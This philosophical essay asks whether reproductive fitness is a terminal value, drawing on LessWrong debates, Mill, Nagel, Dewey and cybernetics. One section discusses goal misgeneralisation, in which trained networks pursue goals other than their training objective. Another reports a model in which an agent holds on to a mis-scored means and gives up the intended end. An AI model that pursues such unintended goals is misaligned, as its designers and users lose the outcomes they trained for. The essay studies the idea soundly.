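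But the reply identifies terminal values by feedback instead of by the earliest cause, so PhilGoetz can no longer say that genetic values are terminal because they lie further back than human ones. Reproduction is also not the only source of feedback. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain and avoids the stove afterwards. A cook tastes the soup and adds salt. These corrections take seconds rather than generations, and they happen within a single person. If feedback determines terminal values, then freedom from pain and the taste of good soup have at least as strong a claim as reproduction to be among that person's terminal values.

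PhilGoetz dismissed everything above the level of reproduction as "variable, inconstant, inconsistent". But a value can change and still be a value, just as a thermostat still has a setting if its owner changes it every day.

### Why people want other things

The main objection to PhilGoetz starts from these nearer kinds of feedback. An early reply to his post held that people pursue proxies for fitness rather than fitness itself, and that those proxies are their terminal values. Sexual pleasure and sweet tastes are examples.

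Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* how this could have happened. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. Our distant ancestors could not have worked this out, but natural selection could favour brains that enjoyed sweet things. The pleasure comes at once, so an animal can learn from it which foods to look for, and animals that looked for sweet foods tended to leave more offspring. In Yudkowsky's account, the rewards for building nests, helping siblings and having sex evolved in a similar way.

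Much later, our ancestors became able to reason about consequences of many kinds. In principle they could have used this ability to pursue fitness directly, but the rewards were already there, and planning how to get more of them took a much smaller change to the brain. Natural selection can't scrap the rewards and rewrite the whole system around a single goal, as a human programmer might have.

The goal of maximising inclusive fitness would also have been hard to pursue. Inclusive fitness depends on the genetic variation that relatives share within a breeding population, which biologists have understood only recently. Helping a chimpanzee is therefore not almost as good for our genetic fitness as helping a twin, even though, by Yudkowsky's figure, we share 95 per cent of our genes with chimpanzees. An ancestor who pursued the goal without knowing this would probably have done it badly. Yudkowsky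 accepts that evolution could in principle have built in the knowledge along with the goal.

He writes that creatures with only that goal would have sex just to reproduce. A grandmother among them would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family's resources, and would then kill herself. Humans instead have what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", including the love of music and of learning.

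This is a plausible history, but nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether it would produce creatures like these again. It is also more compatible with part of PhilGoetz's view than it may seem. Yudkowsky describes evolution as a blind god obsessed with fitness, to whom even survival matters only as a means. If we took this description literally, fitness would be natural selection's terminal value. Humans could still have different terminal values, because they did not inherit that one from the process that produced them.

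PhilGoetz answered the proxies objection by saying that human preferences are "heuristics more than values". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that someone follows because it usually leads to something else. A driver may avoid the motorway at five o'clock to save time, but will take it on hearing that the road is clear. If human desires were heuristics for fitness, people would give them up on learning that they no longer promoted it.

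He also complained that a list of such desires would be mostly things like sweet and salty tastes, which he did not consider the most important things to pass on to the universe in a billion years. An opponent asked why not, but a taste for salt can be terminal whether or not it is important.

### Contraception

Most people still want sex when they know that a contraceptive will work, so they don't want it only as a means to having children. A desire that is only instrumental goes away when the person learns that acting on it won't achieve its goal. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. That person no longer has a reason to drive, and so has no reason to get into the car or take the keys.

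The test has to hold everything else equal, but contraception also removes the fear of an unwanted pregnancy, which may make sex more attractive. So we cannot use it to measure how much of the desire depended on children, but we can tell that not all of it did.

The test also doesn't show that sex itself is a terminal value. If a couple wants sex for pleasure or closeness, and would lose interest if it brought neither, then pleasure or closeness is the terminal value. The same couple may also want sex partly as a means to a child. They may time it by the calendar while they are trying to conceive, then stop timing it once she is pregnant but perhaps continue having sex.

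PhilGoetz could answer that this tests the wrong thing. The feedback he has in mind works over generations, and a desire that no longer leads to children may become rarer. Suppose that, in a population with reliable contraception, 90 per cent of people inherit mainly a desire for sex and have 1.8 children per couple. The other 10 per cent inherit a strong desire for children and have 2.2. Suppose too that people marry within their own group and children always inherit their parents' desires. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of the first group to the second by 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.82. The first group's share falls from 90 per cent to about 55 per cent after ten generations and about 14 per cent after twenty. The figures are invented, but selection could remove a desire in this way, as it removed the working eyes of cave fish.

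Yet everyone in the shrinking group may want sex throughout their adult lives, whether or not it leads to children. The feedback changes how many people have the desire without changing what they want. So if feedback from reproduction gives anything a terminal value, it gives one to the lineage. To reach his conclusion about human values, PhilGoetz also needs to show that each person's terminal values are the same as the lineage's. The feedback view alone does not show this, because a person and a lineage receive different feedback.

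### Soares and Cannell on human success

Nate Soares and Jacob Cannell disagree about how far humans pursue fitness. Both were thinking about whether an artificial intelligence trained towards a goal will go on to pursue it, but their arguments about humans can be considered separately.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that is better at promoting your fitness in the same ways, such as by leading you to safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the offer includes enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Someone who valued beauty only for its effect on fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects his readers would too.

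He also imagines someone killing you and using your atoms to make a being that did everything possible to spread your genes. For a fitness maximiser this would be close to the best possible offer, but most of us would find it horrible. In another case, your children move from their bodies into computers and no longer have genomes. Few parents would think they had lost almost everything they valued.

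These are versions of the change-of-belief test. The offers about scenery and about your atoms maintain or increase your genetic fitness but take away something else you care about, and the question is whether you would mind. In the case of the children, your genes stop spreading but you keep the children, and the question is whether you have lost most of what you valued. The answers are hypothetical and may be wrong in detail, but people would have to be badly mistaken about themselves for fitness to be the only thing they valued. Soares accepts that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since evolution would probably have found it already. People can therefore behave in ways that suit their genes fairly well without valuing fitness, which is why he needs such unusual cases to tell whether they value it.

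Cannell looks at results instead. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he scores the genetic success of a typical great ape species at 1 and that of humans at more than 10,000. He accuses Soares of criticising a detail of evolution's design and ignoring the score. He says humans have become enormously numerous even though methods of contraception are at least 5,000 years old. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out. He admits that this evidence is biased, since we could not be here to look if our own species had failed in the same way.

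The comments under his post dispute how well humans are doing, including whether to count copies of genes or their share of the gene pool. One commenter put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 often given for a stable population, but noted that many developed countries were below 2.1. Another said that people with the most freedom to choose tend to have fewer children. The first replied that such groups would shrink and others would replace them, because selection corrects errors. The second doubted that selection could keep up with changes in culture.

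The number of humans is poor evidence of what humans value, whoever turns out to be right about future birth rates. One of Cannell's defenders suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and said that only cattle do better than humans by that measure, and only because people breed them for food. That doesn't mean cows care more than people do about spreading their genes. A species whose members cared only about spreading their genes could still die out if an asteroid hit the Earth.

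Cannell also thinks that some people consciously pursue something like genetic fitness, and he mentions the old command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the nobility's concern with bloodlines. This evidence bears more directly on motives, but it needs the change-of-belief test too. Suppose a duke discovers that his heir is another man's son. If he does not mind so long as the boy keeps the title and the estate, then he wanted the family name to continue, whatever happened to his genes. If he disinherits the boy in favour of a distant cousin, he may care about blood for its own sake, or he may fear a scandal. Even if he does care about blood for its own sake, his tenants may care about other things.

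PhilGoetz could accept most of what both writers report. He said in the thread that he had feelings he enjoyed and values that did not match those of his genes, and denied only that these values were terminal. Soares's cases refute him if a person's terminal values depend on what that person would choose. But if terminal values depend on what the process that produced the person selects for, neither those cases nor a fall in the birth rate would count against his view.

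## The view that terminal means internally uncaused

It may be a mistake to ask whether fitness is a terminal value without saying for which system, because a person and a lineage receive different feedback. One commenter in the thread came to this position after first calling fitness a terminal value because it exists for its own sake. An opponent objected that there are no sakes outside minds. In the next reply, under *Uncategories and empty categories*, the commenter dropped the word "sake" and defined terminal values as "internally uncaused" and instrumental values as those that a system pursues because they lead, directly or indirectly, to an improvement in the terminal ones.

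The commenter added that "terminal" is a two-place word, meaning it relates two things, as "foreign" does. A yen coin is foreign in France but not in Japan. Likewise, a value may be terminal for one system and instrumental for another.

The view that terminal means internally uncaused resolves part of the disagreement. The opponent wrote that human values are instrumental only from the point of view of evolution, which is not an objective one. PhilGoetz replied that what a system optimises doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. Both could be right, because whether a value is instrumental could depend on which system is being considered but not on who is asking, just as a coin is foreign only relative to a country.

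The definition also does not mention minds. But it only distinguishes a system's terminal values from its instrumental ones, and does not specify what it takes to have values at all. Someone who holds the mind-only view could accept the definition and add that evolution has no values of either kind.

### Exogenous and endogenous

The commenter thought other terms would make the distinction clearer, and wrote that terminal values map "somewhat clearly" onto exogenous values, which come from outside a system, and instrumental values onto endogenous ones, which arise within it. The commenter's example was inclusive genetic fitness, which is exogenous to humans but endogenous to evolution.

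If terminal means exogenous, this makes fitness terminal for humans and instrumental for evolution. The commenter had called fitness terminal because of how natural selection works, so they needed the reverse.

It could be a slip, but the commenter also accepted the opponent's point about physics and called entropy exogenous to evolution. That suggests a hierarchy in which each system takes its end from the level below, so entropy would be terminal for evolution and fitness would be terminal for humans. PhilGoetz's conclusion that human terminal values concern genes would then follow.

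The commenter's own definition of an instrumental value rules out the ladder. If fitness were a terminal value for humans, people would pursue love and friendship because these raise fitness, but evidence from contraception suggests that they mostly don't. Selection also doesn't favour animals for producing more entropy, as the case of the thrifty animals showed.

The way economists use "exogenous" and "endogenous" suggests how to repair this view. In a simple model of the wheat market, rainfall is exogenous because the economist enters it from outside and the model does not explain it. The price of wheat is endogenous because the model calculates it from rainfall and other inputs. The price of haircuts is neither, because it is not in the model.

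Yudkowsky's decision system has the same structure. Its designer enters the utility of the sister's survival, and the system calculates the value of penicillin from that utility and the probabilities. A terminal value is therefore exogenous in the same sense as rainfall. It belongs to the system, but the system does not derive it from anything else it values.

Reproductive fitness shaped most people's values but is not one of them, so for these people it is neither terminal nor instrumental. A woman's love for her brother is one of her values, and it is terminal for her if she did not derive it from another value. If natural selection has any values, fitness is one of them, and it does not derive from a further criterion. So fitness can be terminal for selection while love is terminal for people, which is presumably what the commenter meant.

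Even after the repair, "exogenous" doesn't describe fitness well. Someone chose the thermostat's setting and could have chosen another, but nobody chose reproductive success as the criterion of natural selection. A process with a different criterion would not be natural selection. "Uncaused" is the better word, but it could mean at least three things.

### Three readings of "internally uncaused"

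To call a value internally uncaused could mean any of the following:

- **No inner cause:** nothing inside the system caused the value.
- **No parent value:** no other value of the system caused it.
- **No supporting value:** no other value of the system now sustains it.

We can discard the view that a terminal value must have no internal cause, because no human desire would then be terminal. Hunger, in the sense of wanting to eat, has a cause inside the body. An empty stomach releases a hormone that acts on the brain and makes a person want food. Every other human desire also has causes in the brain.

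Hunger has a stronger claim to being terminal if only a parent value disqualifies it. The hormone that causes hunger is not something the hungry person values, and she did not decide to be hungry in order to get something else. By contrast, a patient who has lost her appetite after an operation may eat lunch because she wants to recover. Her wish to recover is the parent of her wish to eat.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He calls desires unmotivated if they "simply come to us", as appetites and some emotions do, and motivated if we arrive at them by deliberating. A lack of food causes hunger but doesn't motivate it. If a hungry man finds his fridge empty and wants to go shopping, his hunger motivates his desire to shop.

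In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden describes unmotivated desires as the points from which deliberation starts. He admits that this is rough, because one deliberation may start where another ended. Someone who wants a good time tonight may decide to see a film, and then has to choose which film. But she may want the good time only to escape a week of gloom. To find out whether a desire derives from another, we need to look at everything else the person values, not only her latest decision.

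Pigden also points out that watching the film may be what the good time consists of, rather than a means to it. Her desire to see the film still comes from her desire for a good time, and she would no longer want to see it if she heard that it was dull. So a desire can come from another desire even though its object is not a means to anything. "Internally uncaused" therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as "not instrumental".

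Nagel's unmotivated desires also differ from values without a parent. He thought that a belief could sometimes motivate a person without an earlier desire. Suppose a man of thirty starts a pension because he realises that he will need money at seventy. We can say that he wants to be comfortable at seventy, but on Nagel's account this may only mean that the thought of his future moved him, not that a separate desire helped to cause the decision.

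Pigden replies that the argument works only if "desire" is not itself a causal notion, and he thinks it is. If someone has sunburn, it follows logically that the sun burned them, but the sun still caused the burn. In the same way, it may follow from the man's reason for saving that he wants to be comfortable later, while that want still helps cause him to save. If Nagel is right, though, the man's wish to save is motivated, yet it comes from a belief and not from another of his values. On the parent-value reading, the wish would then be terminal even though he saves only for the sake of the income, which is a reason to doubt that reading.

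### Mill's miser

John Stuart Mill described a harder case in *Utilitarianism*. Money has no more appeal in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people first want it for what it will buy. But some later want it for itself, and their desire to have it can grow even as their desire to spend it fades.

Suppose a man saves for years to buy a house by the sea. By sixty he could buy ten such houses, but he no longer wants one, and he hates to see his balance fall. His love of money grew out of his wish for the house. If being caused by another value is enough to make a value instrumental, then he still wants money only as a means, even though it is no longer a means to anything he wants.

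It is a mistake to conclude that human love is instrumental because it can be traced back to the spread of genes. The parent-value reading makes the same mistake about causes within a single life.

We can ask instead whether another value now sustains the miser's love of money. He would go on saving even if he learned that his money would never buy anything he wants, so no other value sustains that love, and this test correctly counts it as terminal. The test also handles a change from terminal to instrumental. A girl sings because she loves singing, becomes a professional, and at fifty sings only for the fee. No other value caused her wish to sing, but her need for money now sustains it, so it has become instrumental.

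Mill thought that money had become part of the miser's happiness and was no longer merely a means to it. If so, the miser's wish for happiness might support his love of money, as the wish for a good time supports the wish to see a film. We could test this by convincing him that hoarding makes him miserable. If he stopped hoarding, his love of money had depended on his wish for happiness, and if he carried on, it no longer did.

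Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes people who expect this kind of change and choose it. A couple may decide to have a child although neither particularly likes children, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps they wanted the experience of being parents. That wish would be an indirect cause of their love for the child, but they don't love the child as a means to the experience.

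Bostrom's other case concerns artificial agents that can change their own goals. An agent may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its promises. It could therefore adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, Bostrom's term for a terminal value, and let others check that it has done so. The agent would adopt this goal because it wants good deals. But the goal reassures the agent's partners only if the agent would still hold it when breaking a promise was more beneficial. If the goal still depended on the wish for good deals, the partners would be right to worry.

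The supporting-value reading needs one restriction. A father may work at loving a difficult son because he wants to be a loving father. That wish helps sustain his love, but he may still care about the boy for the boy's sake. So we should count one value as supporting another only when the support depends on a belief that one thing will lead to, or is part of, another. With that restriction, asking whether a value has a supporting value amounts to applying the change-of-belief test.

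*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a simple model to show how badly an agent can do if it treats a means as an end. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state. Occasionally it reaches a second state, where it loses 1 point per step. It can then stay there or move on to a third state, which gives it a large reward and returns it to the start. The second state is worth visiting only because it leads to the third.

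Suppose the reward is 20 and the agent waits 100 steps, on average, for each chance to leave the ordinary state. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the second state is useful, mistakenly scores it as +1 instead of −1. Under the mistaken scores, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the second state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore does best under those scores by staying in the second state permanently, where it loses 1 per step under the correct scores.

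The second state is a means for the designer, but the agent's scores reward it directly, so it is terminal for the agent. Both can be true because a state is terminal relative to a particular agent. Like the miser, the agent holds on to the means and gives up the end. But the agent's value doesn't derive from another of its own values, because the designer was the one who confused the means with the end.

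### The thermostat

On the best reading, a value is terminal for a system if no other value of that system now supports it. A thermostat's setting of 20 degrees is therefore terminal for the thermostat, because the thermostat has no other value that could support it. The owner's comfort doesn't count because it is outside the thermostat, just as the designer's aims are outside the agent.

A thermostat could also have instrumental values. A more elaborate model might have a weekly energy budget and lower its setting to 16 degrees at night whenever it would otherwise exceed that budget. The night setting depends on the budget, so the setting is instrumental and the budget is terminal. The simpler thermostat has only a terminal value because it is too simple to have instrumental ones.

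Many people will think a definition that gives thermostats terminal values is too broad, and it may cover far more than thermostats. When Yudkowsky's shopper gets into the car to drive to the supermarket, some part of the brain presumably keeps track of the next step. If we treat that part as a system, and leave out whatever part keeps track of the chocolate, getting into the car is terminal for that system. Unless we limit what counts as a system and what counts as a value, almost anything instrumental will be terminal for some system.

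Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) offer such a limit in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They wanted to describe purpose in the same terms for animals and machines, by looking only at behaviour. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

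This is still too loose, because a clockwork car that hits the skirting board also ends up in a definite position relative to another object. The philosopher Richard Taylor later objected to nearly everything in the paper, including the word "correlation".

But the 1943 paper then adds a more exact condition, negative feedback, in which the difference between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo turns left when its target is to its left, whereas the clockwork car, if nudged off course, does not turn back towards the skirting board.

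Before they bring in feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the claim that all machines are purposeful. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but it will fire just as well at random. They later use feedback to compare machines with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors fails in the same way.

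The paper is not quite consistent about whether purposeful behaviour requires feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast to correct once it has started. Perhaps the frog needs signals from the fly before the strike but not during it.

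A thermostat and its boiler together pass the test, because the difference between the temperature and the setting controls the heating. The account therefore includes thermostats, but it still excludes clocks, guns and clockwork cars, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that the internally-uncaused view is empty. No fact about thermostats shows that it is wrong to call the setting a terminal value in this thin sense.

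It is less clear which fact about the room the thermostat would value. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the heating stays off while the rest of the room gets cold, and the feedback detects no error. So the feedback keeps the sensor's reading steady rather than the room's temperature. Nothing in a thermostat distinguishes a warm room from a warm sensor, whereas the mother in Yudkowsky's example would not settle for an illusion that her son was alive.

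Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had defined purpose more strictly in 1917. On his provisional definition, an agent acts with a purpose when it acts because the action agrees with what the agent expects. A thermostat has no expectations, so if the boiler breaks down, it keeps signalling for heat, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would stop turning the dial and call an engineer. The change-of-belief test doesn't apply to a thermostat, because it has no beliefs about what the heating will do.

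The worse problem for the commenter is that a negative-feedback criterion seems to include the thermostat and exclude natural selection. Negative feedback reduces an error until a system reaches a definite state. Reproductive success has no such state, because however many offspring a variant leaves, one that leaves more will displace it. When a variant's odds multiply by 1.1 in every generation, carriers produce more carriers and the process moves further from where it started. Engineers call this positive feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside because it adds to a signal without correcting it.

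Selection does sometimes hold a trait steady. Before modern medicine, very small and very large babies were both more likely to die than those of about three and a half kilograms, so selection kept birth weights near the middle. This looks much more like a thermostat. But selection favours a middling birth weight only because of its effect on survival and reproduction. If medicine removes the danger at both extremes, the pressure towards the middle disappears. Birth weight is therefore instrumental, even though it has something like a set point. Fitness, which was supposed to be terminal, has no set point.

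A defender could drop the requirement of a definite final state and count any process that reliably increases something. Natural selection would then qualify, but there would be less reason to exclude a clock, which reliably increases the number of hours it has counted. The internally-uncaused view therefore has a good account of which values are terminal, but it still lacks an account of which systems have values, because the one that fits thermostats does not fit natural selection.

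### A trained network

The thread appeals to the theory of artificial intelligence, which also distinguishes what people train a system to do from what it ends up pursuing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly small language model, a network that produces text. OpenAI chose the training objectives, and training adjusted the network to improve its scores. This doesn't mean the network has those scores as a goal, any more than people have fitness as one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Researchers now use the term "goal misgeneralisation", which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) applies to agents that pursue goals other than the training reward while keeping their capabilities on the training distribution. On the internally-uncaused view, the training objective is outside the network, and any goal the network acquired would be terminal for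 it if none of its other goals supported that goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems of this kind. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. It pursued the key much less once the key was useless, as we would expect if the goal were instrumental. The remaining pursuit might reflect a small terminal value or a mistake about whether the key was needed. Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity and recovered a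 rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The map is evidence that the network represents where it is going, but it doesn't show whether reaching the goal square is an end in itself or serves a more general goal of following instructions.

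## The view that no value is strictly terminal

The mind-only, feedback and internally-uncaused views disagree about what can have terminal values, but they all divide values into terminal and instrumental. Some writers reject this division. They hold that no value is strictly terminal, and that values differ in how easily we could replace them and how much else depends on them. If these writers are right, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether fitness is natural selection's terminal value.

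### Genes that came first

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for this view on LessWrong with an analogy from biology. Suppose we try to sort a plant's genes into two kinds from the perspective of evolution. Instrumental genes build traits that help the plant reproduce, while terminal genes are the ones the plant passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures sunlight, look terminal because they have changed so little. If we treat them as terminal, we will predict that other genes evolve in whatever ways help pass them on, which is roughly what happens.

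Ngo thinks the prediction succeeds for a different reason. The chlorophyll genes came early, and later genes spread only if they worked well alongside them. Replacing chlorophyll now would disrupt everything that depends on it, but selection doesn't favour chlorophyll for its own sake. Broomrapes, which feed on the roots of other plants, have lost many of their photosynthesis genes. Once their ancestors had another source of food, those genes no longer helped the plants reproduce.

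A commenter described a similar case in computers. Although nobody buys a computer for its old 16-bit mode, modern Intel and AMD processors still start up in it because adding later steps was easier than changing the first one.

Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. We start with a few values and find strategies for satisfying them. Some of these strategies become values themselves, which then lead to new strategies. For example, a girl might join a swimming club to be with a friend, get up at five to train, and come to despise laziness. By forty, she might have lost touch with the friend and stopped swimming, but still despise laziness.

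Ngo would ask which of a person's goals have power over which others, and which the person could most easily replace, rather than which values are terminal. He allows that the distinction between terminal and instrumental values may fit people who have reorganised their goals to match it, but only because they believed in it.

Ngo contrasts this with a picture he associates with Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and later spends them on what it values. An agent that wanted paperclips might spend a very long time acquiring galaxies before it made any paperclips. Ngo thinks people develop their values while gathering resources. When their goals conflict, he recommends forming a new goal that keeps the most important parts of each.

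### Replies to Ngo

One commenter replied that instrumental goals, unlike terminal ones, depend on beliefs, as the change-of-belief test assumes. An instrumental goal can therefore be mistaken if the belief behind it is false.

Ngo's two questions don't capture this difference. A woman with diabetes may find it as hard to give up insulin as to give up her daughter. If doctors cured her diabetes, she would stop wanting insulin, but no medical discovery would make her stop loving her daughter.

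Another commenter thought that Ngo's account makes false predictions if taken as a full description of human values. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, and people fall in love with activities they first tried for no particular reason. Ngo could answer that only some strategies become values. He would then need to explain how a job someone loves differs from one done for the salary, and the natural explanation is that the motivation to do the second depends on a belief about what the work leads to.

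Another reply was that more stable goals may not be more terminal. Competition pushes very different creatures towards similar means, such as getting food and avoiding danger, but leaves their ends more room to vary. The means may therefore be more stable than the ends over evolutionary time.

One critic argued that there are terminal genes, because every gene favours itself. On this view, an organism is a temporary coalition of genes, and any of them will spread to the detriment of the others if it can. A gene drive does this by passing to more than half of its carriers' offspring. Suppose a rare gene passes to 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring instead of the usual 50, but its carriers have 40 per cent fewer offspring. For each offspring that another animal has, a carrier has 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 offspring inherit the gene. The figure for an ordinary gene is 0.5, so the harmful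 gene spreads. This is a good reason to explain adaptations in terms of genes, but it makes the gene's spread a terminal value only if something without wants can have terminal values.

Another commenter compared a person's goals to a company. The founders hire managers, who hire staff, and the company usually fires people who stop being useful. But some become hard to remove and come to influence the founders. The commenter asked whether the founders should press a button that would prevent this without any downside. If they should, perfectly rational agents might keep their means and ends separate even though people do not.

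Ngo answered a related objection by saying that nobody can create a goal without making it terminal to some extent, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence on its culture. His critic asked why not. In small cases we can work out what to do directly from the goal, and a man who drives to a shop for milk does not start to value the drive for its own sake. Even if larger plans required lasting new goals, that would explain why terminal values multiply but would not show that none exist.

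A writer responding later to Ngo tried to keep what was useful in the old distinction. Suppose someone wants caffeine and goes to get coffee, but the machine is broken and there is tea. They should then stop pursuing coffee. The writer calls such a pursuit "managed", because a further goal can restrict it or call it off, and calls a goal "unmanaged" if nothing else in the person can do so. Management comes in degrees, but the writer suspects that most cases are close to one end or the other. The words "child" and "adult" are useful for a similar reason, even though some people, such as seventeen-year-olds, are near the boundary.

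### Where a chess program stops calculating

Perhaps all human values are instrumental, and we call a value terminal when we stop asking what it leads to. Similarly, a chess program usually cannot calculate to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is, perhaps by counting pieces. A commenter under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* pointed out that these positions are "terminal" only because the program stops calculating there. People have no final position to evaluate either, because they care about what happens even after their deaths.

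Another commenter replied that only wins, losses and draws are terminal for the player, because a terminal value is about what an agent prefers rather than where it stops thinking.

We can check this by letting the program search further ahead. Suppose it can capture a rook, which it scores at 5, or make a quiet move, which it scores at 0. When it searches three moves ahead, it takes the rook. When it searches six moves ahead, it finds that taking the rook leads to its own checkmate, which it scores at minus 1,000, so it makes the quiet move. The 5 points were a rough estimate of how much the rook would help it win, and the program drops that estimate once its search reaches the result.

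Programmers have worked out whether each chess position with seven or fewer pieces is a win, a loss or a draw with best play. A program that looks up these results doesn't need to estimate them, but it must still rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

A value can be terminal without coming last, so the fact that human life has no final position does not show that no value is terminal. Chess gives points only at the end, but a person can value an evening with friends whatever happens the next day.

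Another reply under the post imagined an agent that cares only about eating. Suppose a meal is worth 1 in itself, and eating it gives the agent a 1/2 chance of a second meal, a 1/4 chance of a third, and so on. The later meals add

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

so the first meal is worth 2 in total, half of it terminal and half instrumental. The series never ends, and yet the agent has a terminal value. If meals were worth nothing in themselves, every term would be 0, and eating now would be a means to nothing. Aristotle's regress argument makes the same point without numbers.

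A meal can have both terminal and instrumental value without blurring the distinction between them, just as copper and zinc remain different metals when mixed in brass. But the commenter also described "quasi-terminal" values, which might blur it. A brain cannot add up all the consequences of an action every time, so it stores the total as a quasi-terminal value and rarely recalculates it.

A teacher has always got up at six so as not to be late for school. On the first Monday of her retirement she feels that she ought to get up at six, though she knows she has nowhere to be. By Christmas the feeling has gone. Under the change-of-belief test, getting up early looks terminal on that Monday and instrumental at Christmas, and the test doesn't specify how long to wait. This is a better argument for degrees than the chess program, because it doesn't depend on the teacher having failed to think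 far enough ahead. Her belief is already right, but her feeling takes longer to change.

### Do human brains fit the distinction?

Apart from his argument about genes, PhilGoetz claimed that nobody can divide human values into terminal and instrumental ones. He traced the idea of such a division to mathematics, symbolic logic and early artificial intelligence, and said that human brains do not work that way. He wrote that people change their values over time because they don't really have terminal values.

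A commenter replied that he had not made his case, and that the distinction between terminal and instrumental values applies to any goal-directed agent, however it is built. The commenter is right that the agent's construction doesn't matter, because we can ask what someone would want if her beliefs changed without knowing how her brain stores the answer. Values can also change and still be terminal, as the case of the music lover's stroke showed.

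But the reply depends on people being goal-directed enough for the question to have a stable answer. In another discussion, a commenter suggested that people are only approximately goal-directed. Animal brains learn from rewards, and pursuing fixed ends through a set of means is an efficient way to get rewards, so behaviour drifts towards that pattern without ever quite matching it. The same behaviour may look like the pursuit of an end one year and of a means the next. The commenter compared this to a program that turns random dots into pictures of faces, at first putting eyes and mouths in odd places and then gradually moving them to where they belong. If this is right, the distinction is an idealisation that describes some people and some of their values better than others.

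### Dewey on means and ends

The American philosopher John Dewey gave a fuller argument against fixed ends in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He held that an end is a consequence we foresee and use to decide what to do now. He called ends "terminals of deliberation" because they stop our thinking and start us acting. A sailor heads for a harbour, for example, but reaching it only begins some other activity. Dewey also argued that people threw things before they had targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make throwing more interesting. The target is therefore a means of improving the throwing, and new activities will keep suggesting new ends.

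The standard objection to this view is that if we judge everything by its consequences, we never reach anything that makes the consequences good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, Dewey answered that we cannot fully judge an end until we know what reaching it involves. In the entry's example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to span it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance, so the lake begins to seem less attractive.

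In that example, she may value the lake as much as before and reject only the plan for reaching it. Suppose that reaching the lake is worth 5 to her, a fall would cost her 20, and she has a 40 per cent chance of falling. Crossing is then worth (0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 20) = −5, so she stays where she is. If someone lent her a wide plank that made a fall unlikely, she would cross, because reaching the lake is still worth 5 to her.

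Dewey's case of a man buying a suit is more persuasive. The man usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit for job interviews, which makes style useful to him. He might give style more weight only for that reason, but Dewey thought that deliberation could also change what he likes, so that he leaves the shop caring more about style than he did before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a quality is intrinsic or instrumental depends on how a person regards it at the time. People can even admire a well-balanced tool for its own sake.

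So reasoning about means can change our ends, but this doesn't show that we have no ends while we reason. Dewey conceded that judgement eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear", though he added that we may later reconsider whatever we now hold dear. A defender of terminal values can accept this, because a terminal value need not be permanent.

### Degrees of terminality in natural selection

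If values are terminal only to a degree, fitness seems about as terminal as anything could be. Every inherited trait spreads or disappears partly according to its effect on reproduction, and no trait can replace reproduction as the criterion. In Ngo's analogy, chlorophyll genes are not terminal because selection would keep a replacement that worked better, and "better" here means better for reproduction. The analogy therefore rules out terminal genes by giving fitness the role of a terminal value.

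But fitness gets this high score trivially, because it is by definition the criterion of natural selection. A river always runs downhill, however often it changes course, but few people would conclude that it values running downhill. Asking how replaceable something is can help us compare a creature's goals, but it doesn't show whether a river or natural selection has any.

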